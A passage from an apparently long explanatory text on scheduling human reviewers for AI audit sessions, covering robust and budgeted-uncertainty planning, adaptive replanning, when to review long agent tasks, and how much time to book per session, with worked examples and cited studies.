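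For several operators, the method in Yao and Wang's *Optimal Real-Time Human Attention Allocation and Scheduling* (2024) recalculates the schedule only when there are more requests than operators to handle them. Their simulations assume that all operators have the same skills and that the length of each task is known.

### A common pool or reviewers for each project

An organisation with several projects can share one pool of reviewers among them or reserve some reviewers for each. With a shared pool, it can send reviewers wherever work has piled up, but one project's problems can delay another.

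Suppose sessions A, B and E belong to one project and C, D and F to another. Reserving one reviewer for each project gives plan 1, with a makespan of 12. Pooling the reviewers and assigning sessions in order from A to F gives plan 2, with a makespan of 13 but a slightly lower weighted completion time (129 compared with 133). In a third arrangement, each reviewer does their own project's two most urgent sessions and then takes E or F, whichever comes next. This requires only partial cross-training and also gives plan 1 if no session overruns. The table shows what happens if B takes ten hours.

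| Arrangement | Makespan | Weighted completion time, first project | Weighted completion time, second project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved reviewers | 18 | 134 | 53 | 187 |
| Common pool | 16 | 116 | 69 | 185 |
| Only E and F shared | 16 | 122 | 57 | 179 |

The pool mostly shifts the delay from the first project to the second. Sharing only E and F reduces the makespan by the same amount, with much less interference. But sharing only these two doesn't help with every overrun. If E takes twelve hours instead of six, it is already under way when the problem appears, and the makespan is 18 hours, the same as with reserved reviewers. The pool would finish at hour 17 because it starts E earlier.

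Pools also give managers a reason to exaggerate their projects' weights. If the second project's manager doubles all three of its weights, the review order doesn't change when each project has its own reviewer. In the pool, C and D move ahead of B, and B finishes at hour 7 instead of hour 4. A pool therefore needs someone outside the projects to set the weights, or at least to compare them.

Reviewers also need time to learn about each project. If this takes an hour per reviewer per project, two reviewers who are each reserved for one project use two of the team's four spare hours. In the pool, both reviewers have to learn both projects, which uses all four hours.

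In Motl and Kordík's study, many engagements fell at the same time of year, so without the 41 substitutions of one seniority level for another, the firm would have needed at least five new auditors instead of two. But a senior auditor who does a junior's work isn't available for anything else, so this kind of partial flexibility is useful mainly when senior staff have time to spare.

The same firm later planned work for all 299 of its auditors. Motl and Kordík divided them into four groups, by region and by whether they audited banks, and scheduled each group separately. Computing time fell from 6.6 hours to 2.3, and the plan was no worse. Few auditors would have crossed those boundaries anyway. Dividing reviewers this way probably does little harm to an AI audit team's schedule if its projects already need different skills or clearances, and more if anyone could do any of the work.

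## Plans that hold when reviews overrun

Two ways of dividing the six sessions give each reviewer 12 nominal hours. In the first, one reviewer takes A, B and E and the other takes C, D and F. In the second, one takes A, E and F and the other takes B, C and D. If B and E both run to their longest, the reviewer who has both under the first split works 24 hours, while neither reviewer works more than 18 hours under the second.

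*Robust optimisation* is a way of choosing between such plans before work starts. The planner decides which durations to plan for (the uncertainty set), works out each plan's worst result over that set, and picks the plan whose worst result is best. This requires no probabilities, so it suits a team with few records. *An Adaptive Robust Optimization Model for Parallel Machine Scheduling* (Cohen, Postek and Shtern, 2021) gives the example of a company making prototype phone parts for the first time. A team auditing a new kind of agent is in much the same position.

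### Intervals, scenarios and budgets

The simplest uncertainty set gives each session a shortest and a longest length and lets them vary independently. For makespan or weighted completion time, the worst case is then that every session runs for its longest length, so the planner can solve the ordinary problem with those lengths. The six sessions then total 41 hours, and the best split takes 21 hours. But if each session had an independent one-in-five chance of a full overrun, all six would overrun together only about once in 15,600 rounds.

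A planner can instead list *scenarios*, each giving a length for every session. Scenarios can represent shared causes, such as a faulty transcript viewer that lengthens everything by 40%. But if the planner leaves a scenario out, the plan may take longer than its calculated worst case. Suppose the list has one scenario in which only B overruns and another in which only E does. The best plan then gives B and E to one reviewer and the remaining four sessions to the other, with a worst case of 16 hours. If B and E both overrun, a scenario the planner didn't list, that plan takes 22 hours.

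Bertsimas and Sim proposed the budget of uncertainty in the early 2000s as a compromise. The planner assumes that at most Γ sessions overrun fully, without specifying which ones. With Γ = 2, the six sessions have 22 possible cases: no overrun, six single overruns and 15 pairs. *A Parameterized Complexity View on Robust Scheduling with Budgeted Uncertainty* (Goldberg and Shabtay, 2026) also mentions ellipsoidal sets, which give probability guarantees but usually make scheduling problems too hard to solve.

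### The worst case under a budget

To find a plan's worst makespan, imagine an opponent who sees the plan and then picks up to Γ sessions to overrun. The makespan is the longest load of any reviewer. The opponent therefore gains nothing by spreading overruns among several people, and should choose one reviewer and lengthen that person's sessions as much as possible. Bougeret, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation results for makespan minimization with budgeted uncertainty*, use this argument to reduce the worst case to a short formula:

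worst load = sum of the reviewer's nominal hours + the Γ largest possible overruns among the reviewer's sessions

The plan's worst makespan is the largest of these loads. Reviews A, B and E can overrun by 1, 6 and 6 hours, so with Γ = 2 the worst load for the reviewer who has them is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 hours. In the other even split, the worst load is 12 + 6 + 1 = 19 hours for the reviewer with A, E and F, and 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 hours for the reviewer with B, C and D.

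| Γ | A, B, E and C, D, F | A, E, F and B, C, D | B, E and A, C, D, F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 or more | 25 | 21 | 22 |

With Γ = 2, no split of the six sessions has a worst case below 20 hours. Separating B and E saves four hours in the worst case, adds nothing to the nominal makespan, and raises the weighted completion time only 4 above its lowest value. At seven hours a week, the team could promise all six reports in just under three weeks instead of almost three and a half.

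The best plan for Γ = 1, where only one session can overrun, is quite different. It gives B and E to a reviewer who does nothing else, because that person has only ten nominal hours and can absorb either overrun. The incomplete list of scenarios produced the same plan, and it fails in the same way when both sessions overrun.

That plan is also the best available with Γ = 2 if only one reviewer is cleared for B and E. Its worst case is 22 hours and its nominal makespan is 14 hours. Clearing the second reviewer for either session would cut these to 20 and 12 hours.

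For longer lists, the planner can add the worst case to the mixed-integer programme for assigning reviews. The "Γ largest overruns" aren't a linear expression, but there is a way round this. Write dⱼ for the possible overrun of session j. For any number λ of at least zero, the Γ largest overruns add up to at most

Γλ + Σ max(dⱼ − λ, 0)

because each overrun is at most λ plus its own excess over λ. The two are equal when λ is the Γth largest overrun. For B, C and D, with overruns of 6, 1 and 2 hours, λ = 2 gives 4 + 4 = 8, as it should. The programme therefore gets one extra unknown λᵢ for each reviewer and one extra unknown uᵢⱼ for each reviewer and session, none of them negative, with the constraints

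T ≥ Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ + Γλᵢ + Σⱼ uᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼxᵢⱼ − λᵢ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if reviewer i does session j, and pⱼ is the session's nominal length. Since the software minimises T, it finds the right λᵢ by itself.

#### Promising some sessions and not others

None of these plans fits into the 14 hours that each reviewer has before the launch, but with Γ = 2 the team can still promise five of the six sessions by then. One reviewer does B and C, the other does A, D and F, and each of them needs at most 14 hours. Whoever is free first then does E. If nothing overruns, E starts at hour 7 and finishes at hour 13, so the team will often deliver all six. A team that used intervals could promise only four, because even without E the longest lengths add up to 29 hours, and the two reviewers have only 28 between them.

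Promising that each session will finish on time is different from limiting how many finish late. Suppose one reviewer does A and then B, with A due at hour 2 and B at hour 7, and one of the two may overrun. Whichever overruns will be late, so the reviewer can't promise to finish either on time, but at most one will be late. Goldberg and Shabtay study promises for individual sessions, which matter when project teams plan around their own report. Bougeret and others earlier studied the largest number of jobs that could be late, which is closer to what a manager of the whole programme would track.

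#### Weighted completion time

How much an overrun raises the total weighted completion time depends on the reviews that come after it. When a single reviewer works in Smith's order, A to F, an extra hour on B adds 17 to the total, but an extra hour on E adds only 4. The worst pair of overruns is B and E, which together raise the total from 211 to 337.

For Γ = 2, the order A, C, D, B, E, F has the lowest worst-case total, 319. Its total is 231 if nothing overruns. B, the session with the highest weight, now finishes at hour 14 instead of hour 6, so its overrun delays fewer sessions. Many teams would reject this order because it raises the total by 20 when nothing overruns but lowers the worst-case total by only 18.

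### Drone searches planned from scenarios

Bertuccelli and Cummings applied scenario-based planning to a single operator who searches images from several drones. Search j earns a reward Rⱼ, takes an uncertain time, and can't start until its images are available. The operator can't interrupt a search. The aim is to choose and order searches to maximize the total reward from those finished by time T, when the mission ends.

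The nominal plan treats every search as taking its mean time and fills the mission accordingly. For the robust plan, a computer draws many sets of search times from a lognormal distribution fitted to an earlier experiment. If all images are available from the start, each set m adds one constraint:

(total time of the chosen searches in set m) − T ≤ γ

The software then maximises Σ Rⱼxⱼ − βγ, where xⱼ is 1 for a chosen search and γ is at least zero. This makes γ the longest overrun in any of the sets, and β is the reward the planner would give up to shorten it by one unit. When images arrive at different times, the programme must also calculate separate finishing times for each set.

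For example, the software could add E to the promised work of the reviewer who does B and C before the launch. This would earn E's weight of 3, but could cause an 11-hour overrun if both B and E run long. The software would therefore add E only if β were below 3/11, or about 0.27.

In the first test, all images were available from the start, missions lasted from 50 to 500 time units, and the robust plan used 100 sets of search times. With a moderate β, the robust plan doubled the nominal plan's average reward in short missions and raised it by about 7% in longer ones. A robust plan can do better even on average because a search still running when the mission ends earns nothing, and in a short mission that search may be worth most of the reward. Too much caution (β of about 0.2) could reduce the average reward to below the nominal plan's.

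A second test simulated 1,000 missions in which images arrived at different times. The robust plan's average reward was 12% lower than the nominal plan's (14.99 compared with 16.99), but it was nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 2.25. If the nominal plan's rewards followed a bell curve, it would still beat the robust plan's average in about four missions out of five. The first test supports the claim of higher average performance in the paper's abstract, but this one doesn't.

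In another comparison, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average reward from 5.44 to 3.84 and the standard deviation from 2.70 to 0.79. The number of sets also affects the plan, because γ depends on the worst one. For a single session with a lognormal spread of σ = 0.6, the longest of 100 draws is typically 4.4 times the median, and the longest of 1,000 is 6.8 times. A planner who asks for more draws to improve accuracy therefore also gets a more cautious plan.

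All of these results come from simulations. Bertuccelli and Cummings wrote in their abstract that they aimed to add trials with human operators, but the paper contains none. Peters and Bertuccelli (2016) returned to the subject in *Robust scheduling strategies for collaborative human-UAV missions*, but no human trial of the 2011 schedules seems to have followed. It is therefore unclear whether operators would follow such schedules, or work at the same speed if they did.

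An audit team could build its scenarios from its own past rounds instead of random draws. It would divide each session's actual length by its estimate and keep the ratios from each round together in one scenario. The scenarios would then include the effects of anything that made several sessions in a round run long. The drone study's random draws leave out these shared effects because they treat each session separately.

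### Changing the plan as reviews finish

So far, each reviewer's sessions have been fixed in advance. Reviewers can finish sooner when sessions overrun if each takes the next session from a shared list whenever they are free. Suppose that each session takes either its nominal or its longest length, at most two overrun, and the list order is E, B, D, F, C, A. If B and E both overrun, B ends at hour 10 and E at hour 12, and the reviewers then split the other four sessions and both finish at hour 18. No schedule could finish this case sooner, because it contains 36 hours of work for two reviewers. No other pair of overruns takes longer, and the nominal makespan is still 12 hours.

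The order of the list matters a lot. With the list A to F, if B overruns, E doesn't start until hour 10, and if E overruns too, it ends at hour 22, compared with 20 hours for the best fixed assignment. Starting the most uncertain sessions first leaves time to move other work around them, but in this example it delays A until the end and raises the nominal weighted completion time to 172.

Cohen and colleagues prove that plans that account for later changes from the beginning have no advantage under interval uncertainty, where fixed assignments, fixed lists and fully adaptive plans all have the same best worst-case makespan. In the worst case every session takes its longest time, so the team learns nothing useful about the remaining sessions from the finished ones. Under a budget of Γ = 2, by contrast, once two sessions have overrun, the team can plan on the rest taking their nominal hours.

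One of their examples has two machines, four tasks and five scenarios. The best fixed assignment guarantees a makespan of 8.5, the best list 8, and the best adaptive plan 7.5. The adaptive plan starts with tasks 1 and 4. Task 1 always takes at least 3 hours when task 2 is short and at most 2.5 when task 2 is long. The scheduler can therefore use task 1's length to decide whether to start task 2 next or leave it until last.

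Cohen and colleagues compared the three kinds of plan on 500 random problems with five tasks each. On average, the makespan that a fixed assignment could guarantee was 9.7% longer than the adaptive plan's, and the makespan that a list could guarantee was 0.7% longer. The differences were much smaller when the scheduler recalculated each plan whenever a machine became free. Planning with fixed assignments then gave an average makespan only 0.9% longer than the adaptive plan's, and the longest makespan in each problem was about 3.5% longer. On these figures, planning for later changes mainly allows a team to promise an earlier date, because a team that replans anyway will finish at nearly the same time.

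The benefit also depends on Γ and the number of tasks. It disappears when Γ is zero or equals the number of tasks, and is largest in between. Cohen and colleagues compare worst cases with those of a scheduler who knows all durations in advance. If all nominal durations are equal and an overrun doubles a task's duration, their bounds for two machines give the following.

| Tasks | Γ | Fixed assignment, at most | Replanning whenever a machine is free, at most |
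|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 25% longer | 25% longer |
| 60 | 20 | 25% longer | 2.5% longer |

With 60 tasks, almost any sensible replanning is good enough because there is always other work to move. The first choices matter more when there are only six tasks. In half of the five-task problems, the fixed-assignment method started with different tasks from the adaptive plan.

#### Limited changes

Some teams can change a plan only a little, because reviewers have prepared for their sessions. *Recoverable* robust plans allow for this. The planner chooses a first plan and may make a limited number of changes once the durations are known. Bold and Goerigk (2020), in *Recoverable Robust Single Machine Scheduling with Polyhedral Uncertainty*, allow a set number of swaps, with each job in at most one. Their example is a store of ageing nuclear waste, where staff inspect the containers before processing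 them and so learn how long each will take. Managers who exchange jobs have to brief each other, and limiting each job to one swap means that each manager needs to meet only one other.

Skimming an agent's logs could serve the same purpose in an audit. Suppose one reviewer plans to do the six sessions in order from A to F, but learns from the logs before starting that B will take ten hours. Swapping only B and D lowers the weighted completion time from 313 to 294. The best possible order gives 291.

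Bold and Goerigk (2021), in *Investigating the Recoverable Robust Single Machine Scheduling Problem Under Interval Uncertainty*, instead require a certain number of jobs to keep their position between two rounds of work. They prove that using a single order for both rounds, sorted by each job's total time over the two, at most doubles the combined completion time. If the first round takes the nominal hours in the table of six sessions and the second takes the longest hours, this order is A, C, F, D, B, E. With equal weights, its combined total is 183, compared with 182 for two separately chosen orders, so the team would lose almost nothing by keeping the order fixed.

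### Regret and partly known distributions

The worst case over an uncertainty set is often bad for every plan. A plan's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best plan for the durations that actually occur. A regret-based planner minimises the largest regret. Suppose again that one reviewer does all six sessions, and only B is uncertain.

| Order | Regret if B takes 4 hours | Regret if B takes 10 hours |
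|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 0 | 22 |
| A, C, B, D, E, F | 6 | 10 |
| A, C, D, B, E, F | 20 | 0 |

A planner who looks only at the worst total would choose the last order, because the total is highest when B takes ten hours and the last order is best in that case. Minimising the largest regret leads to the middle order, which does reasonably well either way. Regret is probably closer to how a manager would judge the plan afterwards. But a team can't use regret to work out what date to promise, because it is a difference between two totals.

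*Distributionally robust* planning lies between robust planning and planning on averages. The planner knows something about the distribution of durations, perhaps their means and how they vary together, and protects the plan against every distribution consistent with that knowledge. Bold and Goerigk's 2020 review describes work by Chang and others from 2017 that uses means and covariances to limit the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average result across the worst cases, with the planner choosing what share of cases to include.

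The average over the worst tenth of cases can be at most the mean plus three standard deviations, whatever the distribution. Five independent sessions with a median of four hours and σ = 0.6 have a mean total of 24 hours and a standard deviation of 7, so the limit is about 45 hours. If half of the variance comes from shared causes, the standard deviation is nearly 12 and the limit is about 59. These limits are far above the 90th percentiles for lognormal times, which are 33 and 39 hours, partly because they apply to the average of the cases beyond that percentile and partly because they allow for distributions very unlike the lognormal. A team that trusts its fitted distribution would do better to use that than these limits.

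### How hard robust plans are to compute

Allowing for uncertain durations can make an easy scheduling problem hard. When durations are known and all sessions have equal weight, one reviewer minimises total completion time by doing the shortest sessions first. If each duration is known only to lie within an interval, ordering sessions by their longest possible durations, shortest first, minimises the worst-case total. But Bold and Goerigk report that the problem becomes NP-hard with only two duration scenarios, or if the planner instead minimises the largest regret over intervals. Bougeret and colleagues report that when a budget limits the overruns, the problem stays easy if all weights are equal but becomes NP-hard if they differ.

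A simple way to limit maximum regret is to minimise total completion time as if every task took the midpoint of its interval. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting plan's maximum regret is at most twice the smallest possible, even if machines work at different speeds.

Finding the smallest makespan is NP-hard even when durations are known, so fast methods aim to get close to it. For interchangeable reviewers and a budget on overruns, Bougeret and colleagues prove that a fast method can come within any chosen percentage of the best plan. For reviewers with different speeds, they guarantee a makespan at most three times the best by turning the problem into one with known durations. The planner picks a target T, counts the full overrun of any session that could overrun by more than T/Γ, and ignores the other overruns. At most Γ of the ignored overruns can happen, and each is at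 most T/Γ, so they add at most T to anyone's load. An existing method for known durations comes within a factor of two of the best makespan, and the ignored overruns raise this to three. If reviewers differ only in overall speed, the same approach can guarantee any factor above two.

No fast method can guarantee a factor below two unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is true even if only one session can overrun and each session has at most three eligible reviewers.

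Goldberg and Shabtay's results, first released in February 2026, concern how many sessions one reviewer can promise to finish on time. When durations are known, a method from 1968 quickly finds the largest number. With a budget, the difficulty of finding it depends on the details of the list.

| What is small | Result |
|---|---|
| Γ | Solvable in polynomial time for each fixed Γ, but the power of the list's length in the computing time probably has to grow with Γ |
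| Number of different due dates | Easy with one, NP-hard with two, but manageable for a few dates if durations are moderate whole numbers |
| Number of sessions that can overrun | Manageable even for long lists, because the explosive part of the computing time depends only on the uncertain sessions |

A review team will often be in one of the easier cases. If all sessions share a single launch date, the threshold λ gives a quick method. The planner tries zero and each possible overrun as λ. For each value, the planner adds max(dⱼ − λ, 0) to each session's nominal length, then selects sessions from shortest to longest as long as their total adjusted length plus Γλ fits in the available time. The largest number of sessions selected in any attempt is the most the reviewer can promise. If only a few sessions out of fifty concern unfamiliar systems, the computing time should stay reasonable even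 with several due dates.

Fully adaptive plans are the hardest to compute. Cohen and colleagues' exact method was practical only for about five tasks. A version that allows one change of plan handled 20, and at moderate values of Γ it guaranteed makespans 2% to 4% shorter than fixed assignments did. For a dozen audits, computing a good fixed assignment and recalculating it after each surprise should be enough, as Cai's results for a shared robot operator also suggest.

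### Choosing Γ

Robust plans are usually criticized for sacrificing ordinary performance to guard against cases that almost never happen. This is a fair criticism of plans that use intervals alone. For plans that also set a budget, its fairness depends on the size of the budget, Γ.

Goldberg and Shabtay give a single-machine version of a formula from Bertsimas and Sim's theory. If a plan is built to withstand Γ overruns, and durations are independent, bounded and symmetric about their nominal values, the chance that the jth promised job is late is at most exp(−Γ²/2j). To keep this below 10%, Γ has to be about 2.15 × √j. For the hundredth job, the plan has to withstand 22 overruns instead of 100. For the third job, Γ is 3.7, which is more than the number of jobs, so the formula doesn't help a reviewer with three sessions. Its conditions are also doubtful for reviews, because review times have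 a long upper tail and often share causes.

With a short list, the team can calculate the risk directly. If each of the six sessions has an independent 20% chance of a full overrun and otherwise takes its nominal hours, the chance of more than two overruns is about 10%. Suppose one model in five is hard to review, and each session has a 60% chance of overrunning if the model is hard and a 10% chance if it isn't. The average is still 20%, but the chance of more than two overruns rises to 18%.

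These percentages overstate the risk to the plan, because most sets of three overruns don't push it past 20 hours. If one reviewer has A, E and F and the other has B, C and D, the makespan exceeds 20 hours only if B, C and D all overrun. The chance of this is 0.8% if overruns are independent and 4.4% with the hard models. If one reviewer has both B and E, the chances of exceeding 20 hours rise to 4% and 8%. So the team should choose a few values of Γ, find the best plan for each, and compare how often those plans would have failed in its past rounds or in simulations.

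It also helps to compare the plans for different values of Γ. In the six-session example, going from Γ = 2 to full protection adds only one hour to the worst case and doesn't require a different split, so a team that chose 2 needn't worry about whether 3 would be better. Going from 1 to 2 reverses the decision about B and E, so the team should find out whether the same cause could make both run long.

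### When to minimise expected cost instead

Minimizing the average is better than minimizing the worst case when the same kind of work recurs, the team has good records, and a bad week can be made up later. In the single-reviewer example, if each session has an independent 20% chance of a full overrun, Smith's order has an average weighted completion time of 246, and the order with the best worst case for Γ = 2 has an average of 261. Using the second order for such a list every week would add 15 a week on average, in order to lower the worst possible total with two overruns by 18, from 337 to 319. The case for minimizing the average is even clearer for a stream of approval requests, because no single request matters much and the averages stabilize quickly.

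Protecting against the worst case makes more sense for a one-off audit before a fixed launch date. Cohen and colleagues point out that an average is little help to someone who will carry out the plan only once, and that estimating it requires a full distribution of durations. Average hours also don't reflect the harm from missing the date, which can be far out of proportion to the length of the delay if the model ships unaudited.

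The two goals can also be combined. For Γ = 2, three splits of the six sessions share the best worst case of 20 hours, but their nominal makespans are 12, 13 and 13. A purely robust method ranks all three equally, so software may return any of them. The planner should therefore fix the worst case at 20 hours and then minimise the expected or nominal cost among the plans that meet it. Solving again with a limit of 21 hours would show how much the last hour of protection adds to that cost.

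## Setting the time and length of each session

After a team decides who will do each session and in what order, it has to schedule a time for each one. If an agent works for hours or days, the team also has to decide when a person should look at the unfinished work.

### When to review a long AI task

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, which An Luo and Jie Ding released in July 2026, models an agent that builds something in T stages, such as a web page with ten sections. The agent doesn't know exactly what its user wants. The user has time for K reviews, and after each one the agent revises everything it has produced so far.

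The model adds the agent's error to the user's reading effort. Error is the squared difference between what the agent produced and what the user wanted. The expected error in the rth stage after a review is ρ(r), which grows with r because the agent drifts away from the user's wishes. The next review cuts the error in those stages to a fraction κ of its size, but the stages after the last review keep all of theirs. A review after stage s takes effort c(s), which grows with s because the user reads the whole draft each time.

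Let d₀ be the number of stages before the first review, d₁ the number between the first and second, and so on. Luo and Ding prove that under these assumptions the gaps that end in a review never get shorter from one to the next, so d₀ ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂ and so on. To see why, suppose the first two gaps are 4 and 3 stages. Swapping them leaves the total error the same, but the first review now comes after stage 3, when there is less to read. If reading takes no time, the best gaps differ by at most one stage.

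The paper also gives an exact algorithm for the case where ρ(r) is proportional to r and reading cost is proportional to s. The algorithm needs only κ and η, where η is the reading cost of one stage divided by the error in the first stage after a review. The planner starts with one stage before each review and none after the last, then adds each remaining stage where it increases the total cost least. Adding a stage to gap j increases the total by κ(dⱼ + 1) + η(K − j), because it delays that review and every later one. Adding a stage after the last review increases it by u + 1, where u is the number of stages already there.

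With ten stages, two reviews, κ = 0.5 and η = 0.6, the planner has eight stages to add to the starting gaps of 1, 1 and 0.

| Stage added | Cost before first review | Cost between reviews | Cost after last review | New gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2nd | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 3rd | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 4th | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 5th | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2, 3, 2 |
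| 6th | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2, 4, 2 |
| 7th | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3, 4, 2 |
| 8th | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3, 4, 3 |

The user should therefore review the work after stages 3 and 7, which leaves the last three stages unreviewed. The theorem does not limit how long or short this final gap can be. Here it is shorter than the gap before it, but if η were above 7, both reviews would come in the first two stages and the other eight would go unreviewed.

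Luo and Ding suggest that users may want to put the last review at the very end. In the example, this moves the reviews to stages 4 and 10 and raises the total cost from 20 to 23.9. The increase is probably justified before a launch, when an error in the last stage may matter far more than it does in the model.

#### Experiments with AI reviewers

Luo and Ding tested five schedules of three reviews each, and one with no reviews, on two tasks of ten stages each. An agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 machine-learning papers in the first task and built ten web pages in the second. AI models acted as the agent, the human reviewer and the judge that scored the results out of 10.

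| Reviews after stages | Related work: score | Related work: tokens read | Web pages: score | Web pages: reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Three reviews were much better than none, whatever their timing. For the related-work sections, timing hardly affected the scores, which differed by at most 0.2 points with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. Late reviews mainly meant more reading. For the web pages, reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave the highest score. Reviewing at nearly even intervals (after stages 2, 5 and 8) scored within 0.18 points of that, and higher than the schedule with the fastest-growing gaps (stages 1, 4 and 9).

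This is weak support for the theorem. Only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 has shrinking gaps, and it also starts last, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. The results on related work also inspired the principle, so they aren't an independent test of it. For the web pages, reading effort was measured as the sum of the stage numbers, which assumes that later reviews take more effort. In each task, the same model reviewed and judged the drafts, so it may have favoured those that followed its own advice.

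#### Do the assumptions hold for people?

Later reviews may not take longer if people read only what is new. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Participants checked the work either only at the end or also at intermediate points. With intermediate checks, the average check took 38% less time because people looked only at the most recent steps. If reading time depends on the number of stages since the last review, the gaps between reviews no longer need to grow. The best gaps in the ten-stage example become 4, 4 and 2.

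The assumption that every review removes the same share of error also looks doubtful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people checking an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. For such errors, κ may be close to 1 no matter how often people review the work. A team could estimate κ by planting known faults and counting how many of them the reviewers miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of test for human oversight in general.

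Errors also build up faster in some parts of a task than in others. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which steps 6 to 9 succeeded 75% of the time and the others 90% or 95%. The best schedule placed checks closer together among the unreliable steps than before or after them.

Their own model minimises total time. After a failed check, the user looks through the steps since the previous check for the first error and tells the agent how to fix it, and the agent redoes everything from there. A program works backwards from the end of the task. For each step the user might just have verified, it finds which step to check next to minimise the expected time remaining.

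In the study, this schedule cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. It saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The agent's work took 78% of the total time, and intermediate checks saved time partly by reducing how much the agent had to redo. A shared reviewer who does something else while the agent works would therefore save less time than the participants did, and would have to switch tasks more often.

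The number of checks may matter more than their exact positions. In simulations of the same three tasks, schedules with randomly placed checks were only slightly slower than the calculated schedule, as long as they had the right number of checks on average. That number depends heavily on the agent's reliability. For a 16-step image-editing task, the calculated schedule includes checks of almost every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only a check of the end result if each succeeds 99% of the time.

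Neither model accounts for irreversible actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for concentrating attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and where uncertainty is high. A team should therefore first place a check before every irreversible action, then use a model like Luo and Ding's or Zhou and colleagues' to schedule the remaining checks.

Some checks can't be scheduled in advance. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes reviews both at fixed checkpoints and on request during the run, for example when costs mount or the agent behaves unusually. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) uses thresholds of ten tool calls or five minutes of execution for an agent's review of its own work, but thresholds that low would overwhelm human reviewers.

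### How much time to book for one session

Suppose a reviewer has an audit in the morning and a red-team exercise with three outside specialists afterwards. If the audit runs over, the specialists wait. If it ends early, the reviewer has nothing to do until they arrive.

Sun and Li (2011), in *Optimizing Surgery Start Times for a Single Operating Room via Simulation*, treat booking time for a single operation as a newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cₒ be the cost of each hour of overrun and Cₑ the cost of each idle hour. Booking a few more minutes adds idle time if the session would have finished by then, and saves waiting if it wouldn't. At the best slot length r, the two effects balance:

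Cₑ × P(session takes less than r) = Cₒ × P(session takes more than r)

The team should therefore book enough time for a share Cₒ/(Cₒ + Cₑ) of sessions to finish within the booked time. If keeping three specialists waiting for an hour costs three times as much as leaving the reviewer idle for an hour, that share is 3/4.

If a session's length is lognormal with a median of 4 hours and σ = 0.6, its 75th percentile is 4 × exp(0.674 × 0.6), or about 6 hours. The table compares a booking of that length with others, counting each idle hour as 1 and each hour of overrun as 3.

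| Hours booked | Chance of overrun | Average overrun (hours) | Average idle time (hours) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (median) | 50% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| 4.8 (mean) | 38% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 6.0 | 25% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 8.6 | 10% | 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Booking the mean costs only 7% more than the best choice, so a rough estimate of the ratio of overrun cost to idleness cost is often enough. The best booking would be the mean if overruns were about 1.6 times as costly as idleness, and the shorter median if the two were equally costly.

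The right ratio varies from place to place. Preliminary results in *An Empirical Examination of Scheduling Decisions in Peri-operative Services* (2012) suggest that managers at one hospital considered overtime more costly than idle time in the operating room but less costly in the unit that prepares patients. An audit team can lower its idle cost by keeping a list of short approval checks for spare hours. If nobody else needs to attend the next session, the team doesn't need to fix its start time, and the reviewer can start it early.

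### Several sessions in a row

Delays carry over from one session to the next, but time saved usually doesn't. If each session starts no earlier than planned, then

next session's delay = max(0, this session's delay + its actual length − its slot)

Suppose three sessions have two-hour slots. If the first takes three hours and the second an hour and a half, the third starts half an hour late. If the first takes only one hour, the reviewer waits an hour for the second to start, so the hour saved can't make up for a later overrun.

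As a result, delays grow through the day even if every slot equals the session's average length. If session lengths vary independently and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour, the second session starts 24 minutes late on average, the third 41 and the fourth 55. *Why can't my procedures start on time?* estimates that about half of the operations after the first start late because earlier ones overrun.

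Hospital records show that average delays don't always grow through the day. Wachtel and Dexter (2009), in *Influence of the operating room schedule on tardiness from scheduled start times*, found that lateness in two surgical suites grew with the total length of the preceding operations, but fell for operations scheduled six hours or more into the day. Balzer, Raackow and colleagues (2017), in *Timeliness of Operating Room Case Planning and Time Utilization*, analysed 13,547 planned operations at a German hospital. On average, first operations started 21 minutes later than listed in the 7 a.m. schedule, second operations 23 minutes later and subsequent ones 19 minutes later. The standard deviation rose from 45 minutes for first operations to 61 for second operations and 74 for subsequent ones.

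The average didn't keep growing there partly because some operations started early. Among those that started more than ten minutes off schedule, only 8% of first operations were early, compared with 40% of fifth operations. Review sessions can also start early if everybody is available, so the formula for delays will often overestimate them, though the start times of later sessions are still hard to predict.

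#### Where to put the spare time

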